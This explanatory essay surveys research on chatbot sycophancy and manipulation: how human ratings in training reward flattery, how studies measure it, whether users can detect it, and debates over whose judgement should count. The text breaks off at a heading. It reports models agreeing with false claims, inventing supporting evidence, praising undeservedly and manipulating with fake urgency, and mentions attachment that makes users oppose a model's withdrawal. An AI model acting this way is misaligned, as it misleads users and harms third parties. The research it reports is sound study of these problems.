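# Who detects flattery and manipulation by AI models, and whose judgements shape their training

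## What flattery and manipulation mean, and how ratings train a chatbot

Sycophancy, or flattery, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, praise them or validate what they do when the facts or the user's own interests do not warrant it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast collections of writing. Developers then adjust these models using people's judgements of their answers, and consult people again before releasing a new version. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers in the field, and 88.7% agreed that this training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy.

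Suppose two people show a chatbot the same plan for a café, which leaves out rent, and it tells both that the idea is brilliant and they should trust their instincts. One is irritated and presses thumbs-down, while the other is delighted, presses thumbs-up and gives notice at work the next morning. The developer can't tell from either rating that the plan left out rent or that someone quit a job because of the answer. If a model is trained on enough such ratings, whether it flatters people will depend on which reaction is more common among those who rate its answers.

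### Agreement, validation and praise

Sycophancy covers at least three behaviours. One is agreeing with a false claim, as when a model answers a history question correctly, then drops the answer because the user insists on a wrong one. Another is validating conduct, such as telling a user they were right to read a partner's messages. A third is undeserved praise, such as calling a flat poem remarkable.

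A model may reject an argument while overpraising the person who made it, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise*. Praise is also hard to judge from the words alone, since congratulations on adding five and five would be kind to a small child but absurd to a mathematics professor. The researchers therefore scored each reply against the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies on moral questions and 0.3% of replies on chemistry. Overpraise occurs mostly on questions with no agreed answer, where users also have the least to check it against.

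Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with openly giving in to users on checkable facts, and only one dealt with the subtler behaviour of lowering standards or deferring to a user's supposed competence. Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (the opposite of sycophantic) to +3. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference through tone or avoided criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The averages were stable, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only .184, where 1 would mean that any expert could stand in for any other. Even so, 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem.

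Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that uses scripted objections to factual answers, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice. Google could therefore truthfully quote the ELEPHANT result while a competitor quoted the one from SycEval.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a rule with three conditions, meant to hold across all these cases. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a leading question or a claim to expertise. The reply must shift towards that cue. The shift must also make the reply less accurate, less critical of the premise or less honest about uncertainty, or make it omit alternatives that the user ought to hear about. Sympathy for someone going through a divorce does none of these things, so it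 does not count. Nor does a change of answer after the user produces new evidence. A reply in which every sentence is true can still qualify if it leaves out an important objection. The rule depends nearly entirely on the third condition, though, and to apply it a reader must know what a full answer would have contained, which the delighted café planner does not.

Much of the measurement does without human readers altogether. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, sorted existing studies into five methods:

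- giving the model a user's biography and checking whether its answers bend to it
- asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer
- planting misleading keywords in a question
- pairing an image with a false description
- having a second language model grade the replies

None of the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. Only one employed crowdworkers, and it asked them about the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more modest label, such as "agreeableness bias", unless people have been asked whether they find the replies sycophantic. This objection has less force when a model endorses a false claim, because the claim is false however people perceive the reply. The objection is hard to answer for praise and validation, because whether they are excessive depends partly on how the reader takes them.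 Some psychologists have since begun to measure perceived sycophancy, including Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), who present a questionnaire for it in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*.

Even on factual questions, a model's sycophancy score depends on how the test words the user's objections. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, changed SycEval's objections so that the user named a particular answer instead of only expressing doubt. The models then followed the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often.

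### Persuasion and manipulation

Sycophancy mostly confirms what a user already thinks, while persuasion is an attempt to change it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts.

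Suppose someone asks a model whether to move their savings into a certain fund. The model is persuading if it sets out the fees and past returns and then recommends the fund, but manipulating if it invents a midnight deadline and says the clever investors have already moved. Flattery can also be used to manipulate ("someone as sharp as you will see the point"), but most sycophantic answers don't push the user towards a goal of the model's own.

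Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so counting the cues in a transcript is not a reliable way to measure their effect.

Definitions of manipulation also differ in whether the target can be fully aware of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation, as experts often use the term, as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. Under this definition, a person who fully understands what is going on is not being manipulated, so awareness protects people by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition from Akbulut and colleagues can include someone who sees that the midnight deadline is fake and hurries anyway, which makes it possible to test whether noticing manipulation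 helps.

### Noticing and resisting

Detection means noticing that an answer is sycophantic, slanted or manipulative. Resistance means not being influenced by it, whether or not one noticed. Either can occur without the other. A person might recognise a compliment as flattery and still warm to its source, or miss the slant in an answer about vaccines and be unaffected because they made up their mind years ago. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of computer-generated flattery, which found that it improved people's mood and led them to rate the machine more highly, even when they recognised the flattery as insincere or inaccurate.

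Rating buttons measure neither thing directly. The irritated café planner may have noticed something or just disliked the tone. The delighted one may have known that the reply's praise was exaggerated.

Knowledge ought to help people detect flattery and manipulation, but it comes in different forms. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, domain expertise is knowledge of the subject under discussion, and familiarity is how much a person has used chatbots. A cardiologist who has never used a chatbot can still catch a bad answer about heart drugs, while a software engineer who knows exactly why chatbots flatter may miss the same error. A student who talks to a chatbot every evening may have familiarity but neither AI literacy nor domain expertise.

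Researchers usually infer domain expertise from a person's record. Ye and colleagues required at least one relevant publication. To check their own judgements of praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues recruited two schoolteachers with more than 30 years in the classroom. To measure familiarity with AI, researchers typically ask people how often they use it.

AI literacy is awkward to measure. Some instruments test people's knowledge. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* describes one with 30 multiple-choice questions, which range from telling supervised from unsupervised learning to recognising where AI is used in daily life. Knowing these things is different from being able to recognise flattery. More often, researchers ask people to rate their own AI literacy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that 13 of the 16 scales in a 2024 review relied on self-ratings.

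Self-ratings are a poor guide to knowledge of AI. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers in Taiwan a questionnaire and a test. The questionnaire asked whether they agreed that they were skilled at using AI for everyday tasks. The test set them problems, such as identifying which of four classroom jobs calls for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Correlations between the self-ratings and the test scores ranged from .07 to .24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves consistently high but scored low, while another 59 rated themselves low and scored about average.

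Verí pooled three other comparisons, with 2,765 participants in total, and found a correlation of .055, statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three came from one research programme, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it is consistent with the Taiwanese results. *Meta AI literacy scale*, a validation study of one self-rating questionnaire, found that people who use AI more often also rate their AI literacy higher, though not on the subscale about persuasion. A study that groups people by self-rated literacy may therefore be grouping them largely by confidence or habit.

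### From a rating to a trained model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and checks updates to ChatGPT. The company starts with a base model that has learned only to continue text, and tunes it on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the company updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules, and whether users like the answer.

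Developers use people's preferences as a proxy for the quality of an answer because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a formula for a good one. They show paid annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that annotators should have a suitable level of education and excellent English, so they are not a cross-section of users. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, the researchers hired labellers through Scale AI and gave them instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves.

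Human comparisons are too slow and costly to collect for every answer a model might write. So the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts the annotators' choices and can score any answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book gives in one line. With A and B for the two answers, it reads:

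P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt, and r is the score that the reward model assigns to an answer to that prompt. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that an annotator picks A. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by 1, and about 95% when A leads by 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until these probabilities match the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60% of annotators prefer the flattering answer of a pair, that answer ends up with a score about 0.4 higher than the other.

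The formula has no term for who made each choice or why. *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the method has "squashed into one number".

Annotators sometimes favour flattery. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that human raters, and reward models fitted to their judgements, favour agreeable answers over correct ones, and traced sycophancy to this preference. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that approval fully explains sycophancy, at least for factual questions. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer attached and varied who endorsed it. The models followed an apparently credible outside source more often than they followed the user. Telling them that only a private grader would see the reply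 made little difference to how often they followed the user. On this account, models give too much weight to claims in their prompts, including the user's opinion.

Ratings could still be to blame. Training that rewards agreement could instil a general habit of deferring to the prompt, whether or not there is a user to please. The experiment also did not test praise or validation. But its results suggest that crude fixes could make a model resist credible sources as well as users. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

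Ordinary users' ratings reach the model separately. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer without comparing it with another, and only some bother to rate at all. OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating an answer lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. The developer may therefore be able to read the café plan, but not the resignation letter.

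Developers test a model before releasing it. OpenAI says its tests include evaluations on fixed sets of questions, safety checks, and sessions in which its own experts talk to the model, which it calls "vibe checks". Answers to the fixed questions may be scored with an answer key, by human graders or by another language model. Gupta and colleagues checked their model judge against four people on 48 replies and found that it agreed with the majority at least as closely as the four agreed with one another.

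The company then runs A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they use it. The researchers who ran the 2019 experiment had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose labels had trained it, because a good result shows only that the model fits those people's judgements, not that the judgements capture what matters. A/B tests share this problem, since a thumbs-up for flattery counts in the model's favour both in training and in the test.

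## Four views on whose judgement to trust

If approval can reward flattery in both training and testing, developers need some other judgement to check it against. Researchers, developers and users disagree about whose judgement that should be. Some would teach people to recognise flattery and seek out the users who can't. Others think nearly everyone falls for it, so only changing the model will help. A third group would let experts overrule the crowd, and a fourth says that adults who enjoy an affirming chatbot are entitled to one. Few people hold any of these views in full, and several have argued for parts of two.

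### Knowledge protects

On the literacy view, the irritated café planner pressed thumbs-down because they knew something about chatbots or about cafés. Developers hear a lot from people like this, who test models before release and complain articulately afterwards. Flattery only annoys them, so their feedback makes it look like a matter of taste. The planner who was delighted by the flattery gave it a thumbs-up and then gave up a salary because of it.

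Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests one reason AI companies might overlook sycophancy. Many people at the leading companies use "cleverly crafted prompts or model versions" that perform better than what the average user gets, so an expert tester may in effect be talking to a different chatbot. Memory can add to this difference, because ChatGPT stores facts about its users, and OpenAI found that this sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse. Lambert points out that to test for this, the company would have to invent personas covering the range of normal use, which is almost impossible to do completely.

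If that is right, developers should sample the people at risk, such as isolated or very trusting users, and find out what happens to them. OpenAI's planned opt-in "alpha" test, open to users who want to give direct feedback, would probably attract enthusiasts instead.

The other half of the remedy is teaching. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, would start by no longer calling models "sycophantic". They argue that a sycophant flatters to gain something, and a language model wants nothing. They would call models "complacent", meaning that models go along with whatever a prompt assumes, because training has made agreement an easy way to score well. They reserve "sycophantic" for people, such as an executive who keeps a model agreeable so that customers will stay. This puts the blame on developers and institutions, and it teaches users the practical lesson that a model's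 answer tends to reflect the assumptions in their question.

In Germani and Spitale's three-part lesson, students learn about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They also learn that models follow the lead of a prompt, and then practise prompts that invite disagreement. These ask for the arguments on both sides and the claims that experts dispute, rather than an explanation of why something is true. In one exercise, students write a leading prompt and a balanced prompt on the same question and compare the answers, which shows them both the model's compliance and their own bias.

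"Complacent" describes how models handle factual questions well, and it fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models defer to claims in a prompt whether or not the user makes them. It fits praise less well, because a model that calls a flat poem remarkable has done more than leave a claim unchallenged. Complacency is also a human state of mind, so the new word is open to much the same objection as the old one. Definitions such as Li and colleagues' already describe replies without assuming a motive.

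The exercise could work under either name, but a student has to suspect that a question is leading before rewriting it, and Germani and Spitale themselves say that people are largely unaware of their own confirmation bias. They also call better prompting "necessary but insufficient", and warn that relying on users' ingenuity shifts responsibility away from the institutions that promote these systems.

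### Nearly everyone is susceptible

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, make the main experimental case against relying on users' knowledge. Their 2,405 participants considered quarrels, some imaginary and some from their own lives. Those who received affirming replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise than those who received disapproving ones, and they rated the replies more highly. Because the effect held across different kinds of user, the researchers conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". In an earlier version under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote "anyone", adding that this meant "not just vulnerable populations or technologically naive users".

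If well-informed raters are susceptible too, recruiting more of them will not remove flattery from the ratings. General suspicion doesn't seem to help either. Participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but the reply swayed both groups equally. In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the senior researcher, Dan Jurafsky, says users know that models flatter them, but not that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". If he is right, teaching people that chatbots flatter would tell them what they already know.

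Jurafsky concludes that "sycophancy is a safety issue" and needs regulation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits before release to measure how often a model endorses bad conduct. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reports Cheng's view that people build these systems deliberately and can make them less affirming. Some changes may be easy to make. The Stanford team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

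Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, take the argument further by removing human weakness altogether. They simulate a user who weighs evidence by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief. The user starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and has a conversation of 100 rounds:

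1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with the probability they currently give it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 3-in-5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports the opinion it has just heard, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user revises their belief in the light of the reply.

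A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) after each report that supports it. Starting from even odds, the user needs twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it to become 99% confident in it. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. With a flattering one, each confirmation makes the user more likely to voice the same opinion again and have it confirmed again. When π is 1, half of the simulated users become at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

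Chandra and colleagues then simulate an informed user, who understands exactly how the chatbot might flatter and estimates from its replies how often it does. This user goes wrong much less often. But when the chatbot flatters in 10% to 50% of its replies, informed users still reach false certainty significantly more often than they would with an impartial one. Above that range, the flattery becomes easy to spot and the risk falls. A developer who cut flattery from 70% of replies to 40% might therefore leave informed users worse off. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also helps, but it can still choose which truths to mention, and informed users find that harder to detect than made-up claims.

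Even a small remaining risk matters at ChatGPT's scale. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

The simulated user, however, gets evidence only from the chatbot and cannot consult a doctor or a book. In every version of the simulation, users who start closer to the truth, as someone with domain expertise would, become falsely certain less often. The results suggest that good reasoning and a warning don't make anyone immune, but knowledge could still reduce the risk a lot.

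Experts may also be vulnerable to a subtler kind of flattery. In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Goedecke, a blogger who works at a company building AI tools, argues that smart people who dislike open praise are immune only to "clumsy sycophancy", and that the way to flatter them is to raise a mild objection they can easily rebut. This confirms their image of themselves as people who welcome criticism. Goedecke describes a model that suggested reordering an argument and then, in a fresh conversation, suggested changing it back. This is an anecdote, and a model with no stable preference about the order would behave the same way. But if Goedecke is right, tests for agreement and praise will miss the flattery that works best on the people who design those tests.

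### The majority likes flattery

Another group of critics thinks that AI developers hear too much from users like the delighted planner. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, written during the backlash against GPT-4o's flattery, Goedecke warns that the software engineers complaining on Twitter were not typical of OpenAI's users. Goedecke finds it plausible that the average user loves validation, and suspects that the engineers objected mainly because the flattery was so crude.

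Raters who notice flattery can easily be outvoted if they are a minority. Suppose one rater in ten always rejects the flattering answer in a pair, while the other nine choose it 60% of the time. The flattering answer still wins 54% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them will score it higher. The raters who always reject it would have to make up more than one in six raters to reverse the result.

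Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer some evidence that users can approve less of a more accurate model. They instructed one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Under repeated challenges, it gave accurate answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model without those instructions. Participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. But they rated deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, so the experiment is stronger evidence that users penalise candour than that they reward extra flattery.

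On the expertise view, trained judgement should be able to overrule popular approval. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion after releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update. It had released the update because users reacted well to it, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches if the qualitative evidence was poor, even when A/B tests looked good. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks". Lambert thinks this mistake comes naturally to researchers because they habitually trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and he argues that training on human feedback requires "a qualitative eye".

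The case is weaker evidence for expertise than it appears. The testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Their unease proved justified, but one success does not show how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates.

A judge's distance from the conversation may matter as much as their expertise. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Someone with no stake in the café, even someone who knows nothing about AI, can judge the reply more impartially than the person who hopes to own it.

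### Users are entitled to a warm model

Many people know that a chatbot is affirming them and are glad it does. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied six months of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. They estimate from word counts that about 10% of the discussion was favourable to sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. Those who valued it included people dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem. Some said validation had helped them recognise abuse, and some said it had saved their lives. Noshin and colleagues therefore oppose eliminating all sycophancy.

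Participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbots, often valued agreeable replies because they had no comparable human support. One said that looking for affirmation as a trans man could be "long, disheartening, and even transphobic", even within the LGBTQ community. Others disliked the agreeableness. One called chatbots "too pro-me", and another warned that they might never question a user's conduct.

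The Keep4o movement, which campaigned against OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, presented this kind of preference as a matter of rights. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), some campaigners had built the model into their work and many had formed a bond with it. When OpenAI took away their choice of model, their complaints became protests about autonomy and fair procedure. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that campaigners also debated the limits of a provider's power to change a model and the stigma attached to people who rely on one.

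The underlying objection is to paternalism, interfering with competent adults' choices for their own good. Adults don't need an expert's permission to read horoscopes or surround themselves with admiring friends, and it is not obvious why a chatbot's compliments should be different. Calling satisfied users naive also makes the case against flattery impossible to refute, because if liking a flattering answer proves that a rater has poor judgement, no number of satisfied raters could count in the answer's favour.

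One reply is that many users haven't knowingly chosen flattery. Participants in the Stanford experiments thought the affirming and disapproving models were equally objective, and people can't consent to flattery they mistake for an impartial opinion. This argument is weak against Keep4o campaigners, who knew what they liked about GPT-4o, although Jurafsky would say they still didn't know how it was affecting them.

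Harm to other people is harder for defenders of choice to answer. Cheng and colleagues accept that affirmation "may feel supportive", but in their experiments it made people less willing to mend a quarrel. The friend or partner who never gets an apology did not choose to use the chatbot. The objection to paternalism applies to choices that harm only the chooser, and advice about relationships usually affects other people too.

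Critics also question whether the preference is the user's own. Goedecke calls sycophancy a "dark pattern", the designers' term for an interface that tricks people into doing what they would rather not, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Such opposition may not be a sign of manipulation, however, because people also defend things that are good for them, and some Keep4o campaigners had practical reasons. Lasting harm to the user would be stronger evidence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports such harm in its title, and it would be especially serious for anyone who had turned to a chatbot out of loneliness.

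Separating affirmation from sycophancy resolves part of the dispute. Telling a trans man that his identity is real doesn't make a reply less accurate or complete, so it isn't sycophantic under the rule from Li and colleagues. A developer might also keep a warm tone and drop the unearned endorsement, since Cheng and colleagues found that giving replies a friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference to their effect on people's judgement. A conflict remains over users who want the endorsement itself.

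The usual proposal is to let each user set the model's manner. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promises a choice of personalities where safe and feasible. Noshin and colleagues would have a chatbot ask about preferences during the first weeks of use, because people often can't say what they want until they have tried it. They would also have it express more caution on subjects such as health, where one anxious user complained that ChatGPT provided illness statistics on request and made their worry escalate. Somebody still has to choose the default for users who never open the settings and decide which settings are safe.

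### Where the views meet and part

Teaching users and repairing models are compatible. Cheng and colleagues recommend literacy programmes alongside audits, and simulations by Chandra and colleagues found that awareness reduced the danger but didn't remove it. Teaching also complements letting users choose a model's personality. Noshin and colleagues argue for both, since the choice is of little use to someone who doesn't know what an agreeable personality might do to them.

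Supporters of literacy and supporters of expertise could both be right about which way feedback is skewed, even though their claims seem to conflict, because developers consult different people at different stages. Staff and specialists do the hands-on testing and may underrate a harm they never experience, while ordinary users supply the thumbs-up ratings and may reward the behaviour that causes it.

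The sharpest conflict is between trusting experts and trusting users' own choices. Both sides can agree that many users like an affirming model, but one treats this as a bias to correct and the other as a preference to respect. A model that was cooler by default and warmer on request would satisfy some people on each side. It would do little for someone who had quarrelled with a user and wasn't in the conversation, because the users most eager to hear that they were right could switch the endorsement back on.

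Five questions divide the views:

- Can people tell when a chatbot flatters or steers them? Teaching and expert review both depend on the answer being yes, at least for people with the right knowledge.
- Does knowing protect them? If people recognise flattery and it sways them anyway, better-informed users and better-informed raters will both disappoint.
- Whom does it harm? If the harm falls mainly on a few groups, developers can look for it there. If it falls on nearly everyone, they have to change the model for everyone.
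- Whose approval counts now? Adding experts makes sense if the crowd dominates, and adding vulnerable users makes sense if insiders do.
- Who should judge? Evidence about harm can inform this decision but can't settle it, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about when to overrule a user who is happy with the answer.

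## Can people tell when a chatbot flatters or steers them?

People often recognise gushing praise from a chatbot. They are worse at noticing when it politely agrees with a mistake or leaves out the other side of an argument. There is little evidence on whether AI literacy, domain expertise or familiarity helps them notice.

### Students with a sycophantic tutor

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied people in roughly the café planner's position, who know a little about a subject, have some wrong ideas about it and ask a chatbot for help. The 24 participants were undergraduates who had learned the basics of machine learning and averaged about three right answers out of five on a short quiz. They were novices in the subject, but 15 of them used chatbots every day.

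Each student had to repair two small programs, one predicting whether a person has a high income and one predicting wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. In the income data, for example, low earners outnumbered high earners ten to one, so a program could look accurate while missing most high earners.

The students repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a corrective one, and nobody told them that the two differed. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another copy of the model read the student's message and listed the beliefs and misconceptions it found. The sycophantic chatbot received this list with instructions to affirm the student's beliefs, even wrong ones, and never to hint at a better answer. The corrective chatbot received the same list without those instructions, and that was enough to make it correct students.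 If a student asked how to fix underfitting (a model too simple for its data) when the program had the opposite problem, the sycophantic chatbot would suggest a fix for underfitting and the corrective one would point out the mistake.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's score with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked mistaken questions and relied on the answers about as often with one chatbot as with the other. But acting on bad advice took up 47.4% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

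Even so, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and after using it they felt more engaged and thought their program had improved more. A developer would have learned almost nothing about the sycophancy by asking these students whether the chatbot was helpful, and more by asking whether their program had improved.

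In Naveed and Fain's experiments, too, participants rated even the most sycophantic chatbot about as highly as the ordinary one, although the sycophantic one gave accurate answers only 8.7% of the time when a simulated user kept challenging it. This is weaker evidence that people miss sycophancy, because each participant used only one version and discussed policy or improved emails, so the sycophantic chatbot's inaccuracy on factual questions might never have come up.

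After both sessions, Bo and colleagues asked each student whether the chatbots had differed. Seven of the 24 (29%) described something related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Five noticed some other difference, such as formatting or tone, and twelve (50%) noticed no difference. The paper's summary says that 71% detected no differences, but that figure is the share who didn't notice the sycophancy, and it includes the five who noticed something else. With so few students, neither percentage is precise, and the true share who would notice the sycophancy could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

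Some students who saw that a session had gone badly blamed their own prompting. One thought they had asked the sycophantic chatbot uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even a student who said that one chatbot warned of mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas" added that the prompting might have been responsible. This is a reasonable guess, because the way a question is asked does influence a chatbot's answer, but students had put mistaken questions to both chatbots at similar rates. This self-blame also complicates the lesson that Germani and Spitale would teach. A user who has learned that answers reflect prompts may try to ask a better question next time without questioning the answer they already have.

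Knowing that chatbots flatter didn't seem to help much either. In the interviews, twelve students described everyday chatbots giving inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them. Four of them had spotted the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve students. One of the four said that someone who knows the field well can easily identify wrong information, but that they couldn't tell whether they had received any in the experiment.

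That student may be right about expertise, but Bo and colleagues couldn't test whether it helps because they had no expert group. Among their participants, neither knowledge of machine learning nor chatbot use predicted who noticed. This is very weak evidence, since only seven people noticed and the quiz could only detect small differences between novices.

To check that the chatbots behaved as intended, the researchers recruited one outside expert in machine learning, who compared the two chatbots' answers to a sample of questions without knowing which chatbot had written which. When the questions contained misconceptions, the expert judged the sycophantic chatbot more validating 77% of the time and the corrective one 3% of the time. But the expert was looking for validation, had both answers side by side and had no program to fix, so we can't tell how much expertise helped the expert notice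 the sycophancy.

The sycophancy did seem to do less harm to students who used chatbots regularly. Before and after each session, the students rated their confidence in twelve statements about the program, from −100 to 100. In the researchers' statistical model, students who used chatbots less ended up about 22 points less accurate with the sycophantic chatbot than with the corrective one, when accuracy was weighted by confidence. For heavier users the gap was about 4 points. If this holds up in a larger group, regular users may resist some sycophancy without being any better at noticing it.

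The experiment's design could have raised or lowered the share of students who noticed the sycophancy. The sycophancy was stronger than in most real chatbots, which should have made it easier to spot. But students had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and some remembered differences only when the interviewer pressed them. The researchers also told students to begin with their own hypotheses, which may have given the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with.

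### How users say they catch it

Users outside the laboratory have worked out their own ways to detect flattery. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written by 54,014 users in the second half of 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, because many people describe it without knowing the term.

The most common giveaways are stock phrases. Users complained about replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect", or that called them smart and observant no matter what they asked. Some also counted the closing offer "Would you like me to..." as sycophancy. That offer may be an annoying way to keep a conversation going, but it doesn't qualify under Li and colleagues' rule, because it doesn't change the answer. People who rely on phrases like these will catch undeserved praise, but they will also raise some false alarms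 and miss a chatbot that agrees with them in plain language.

Other users ran tests:

- They gave the chatbot an idea they knew was bad. One startup founder proposed weak business logic and found that ChatGPT supported it regardless.
- They pretended to be someone else, to see whether the verdict changed.
- They compared the answer with other models, search results, books or earlier versions of ChatGPT.
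- They looked for contradictions. One user had seen ChatGPT reverse itself on subjects from dental care to car trouble.

The founder's test is the best of these because it has a known right answer. The delighted café planner could have submitted a second plan, for a café with no customers, to see whether ChatGPT called that brilliant too. If it did, the planner would have had good reason to distrust the praise, although the test wouldn't have revealed that the real plan left out rent.

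Comparing chatbots is less reliable. Two models may share a bad habit, and when they disagree, the more critical one isn't necessarily right. Contradictions aren't clear evidence either, because a chatbot's answers vary somewhat by chance. A user can run a much stronger test by asking the same question in several fresh conversations and changing only the opinion they express. If the answer keeps changing with the opinion, chance is an unlikely explanation.

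People can also misremember when a chatbot changed. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable, but OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April. The user may have been thinking of the version that replaced that update, though people could easily misdate a change in a product that keeps being updated.

Noshin and colleagues can't say how many users detect sycophancy, because their sample includes only people who noticed something and chose to post about it, or who replied to those posts. People who believed ChatGPT's praise would have had no reason to complain about it. The figure of 54,014 includes everyone who joined the discussions, not just those who caught a chatbot flattering them. The posts are good evidence of how people detect flattery when they do, but without the original conversations nobody can check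 how often they were right.

### Open praise and quiet agreement

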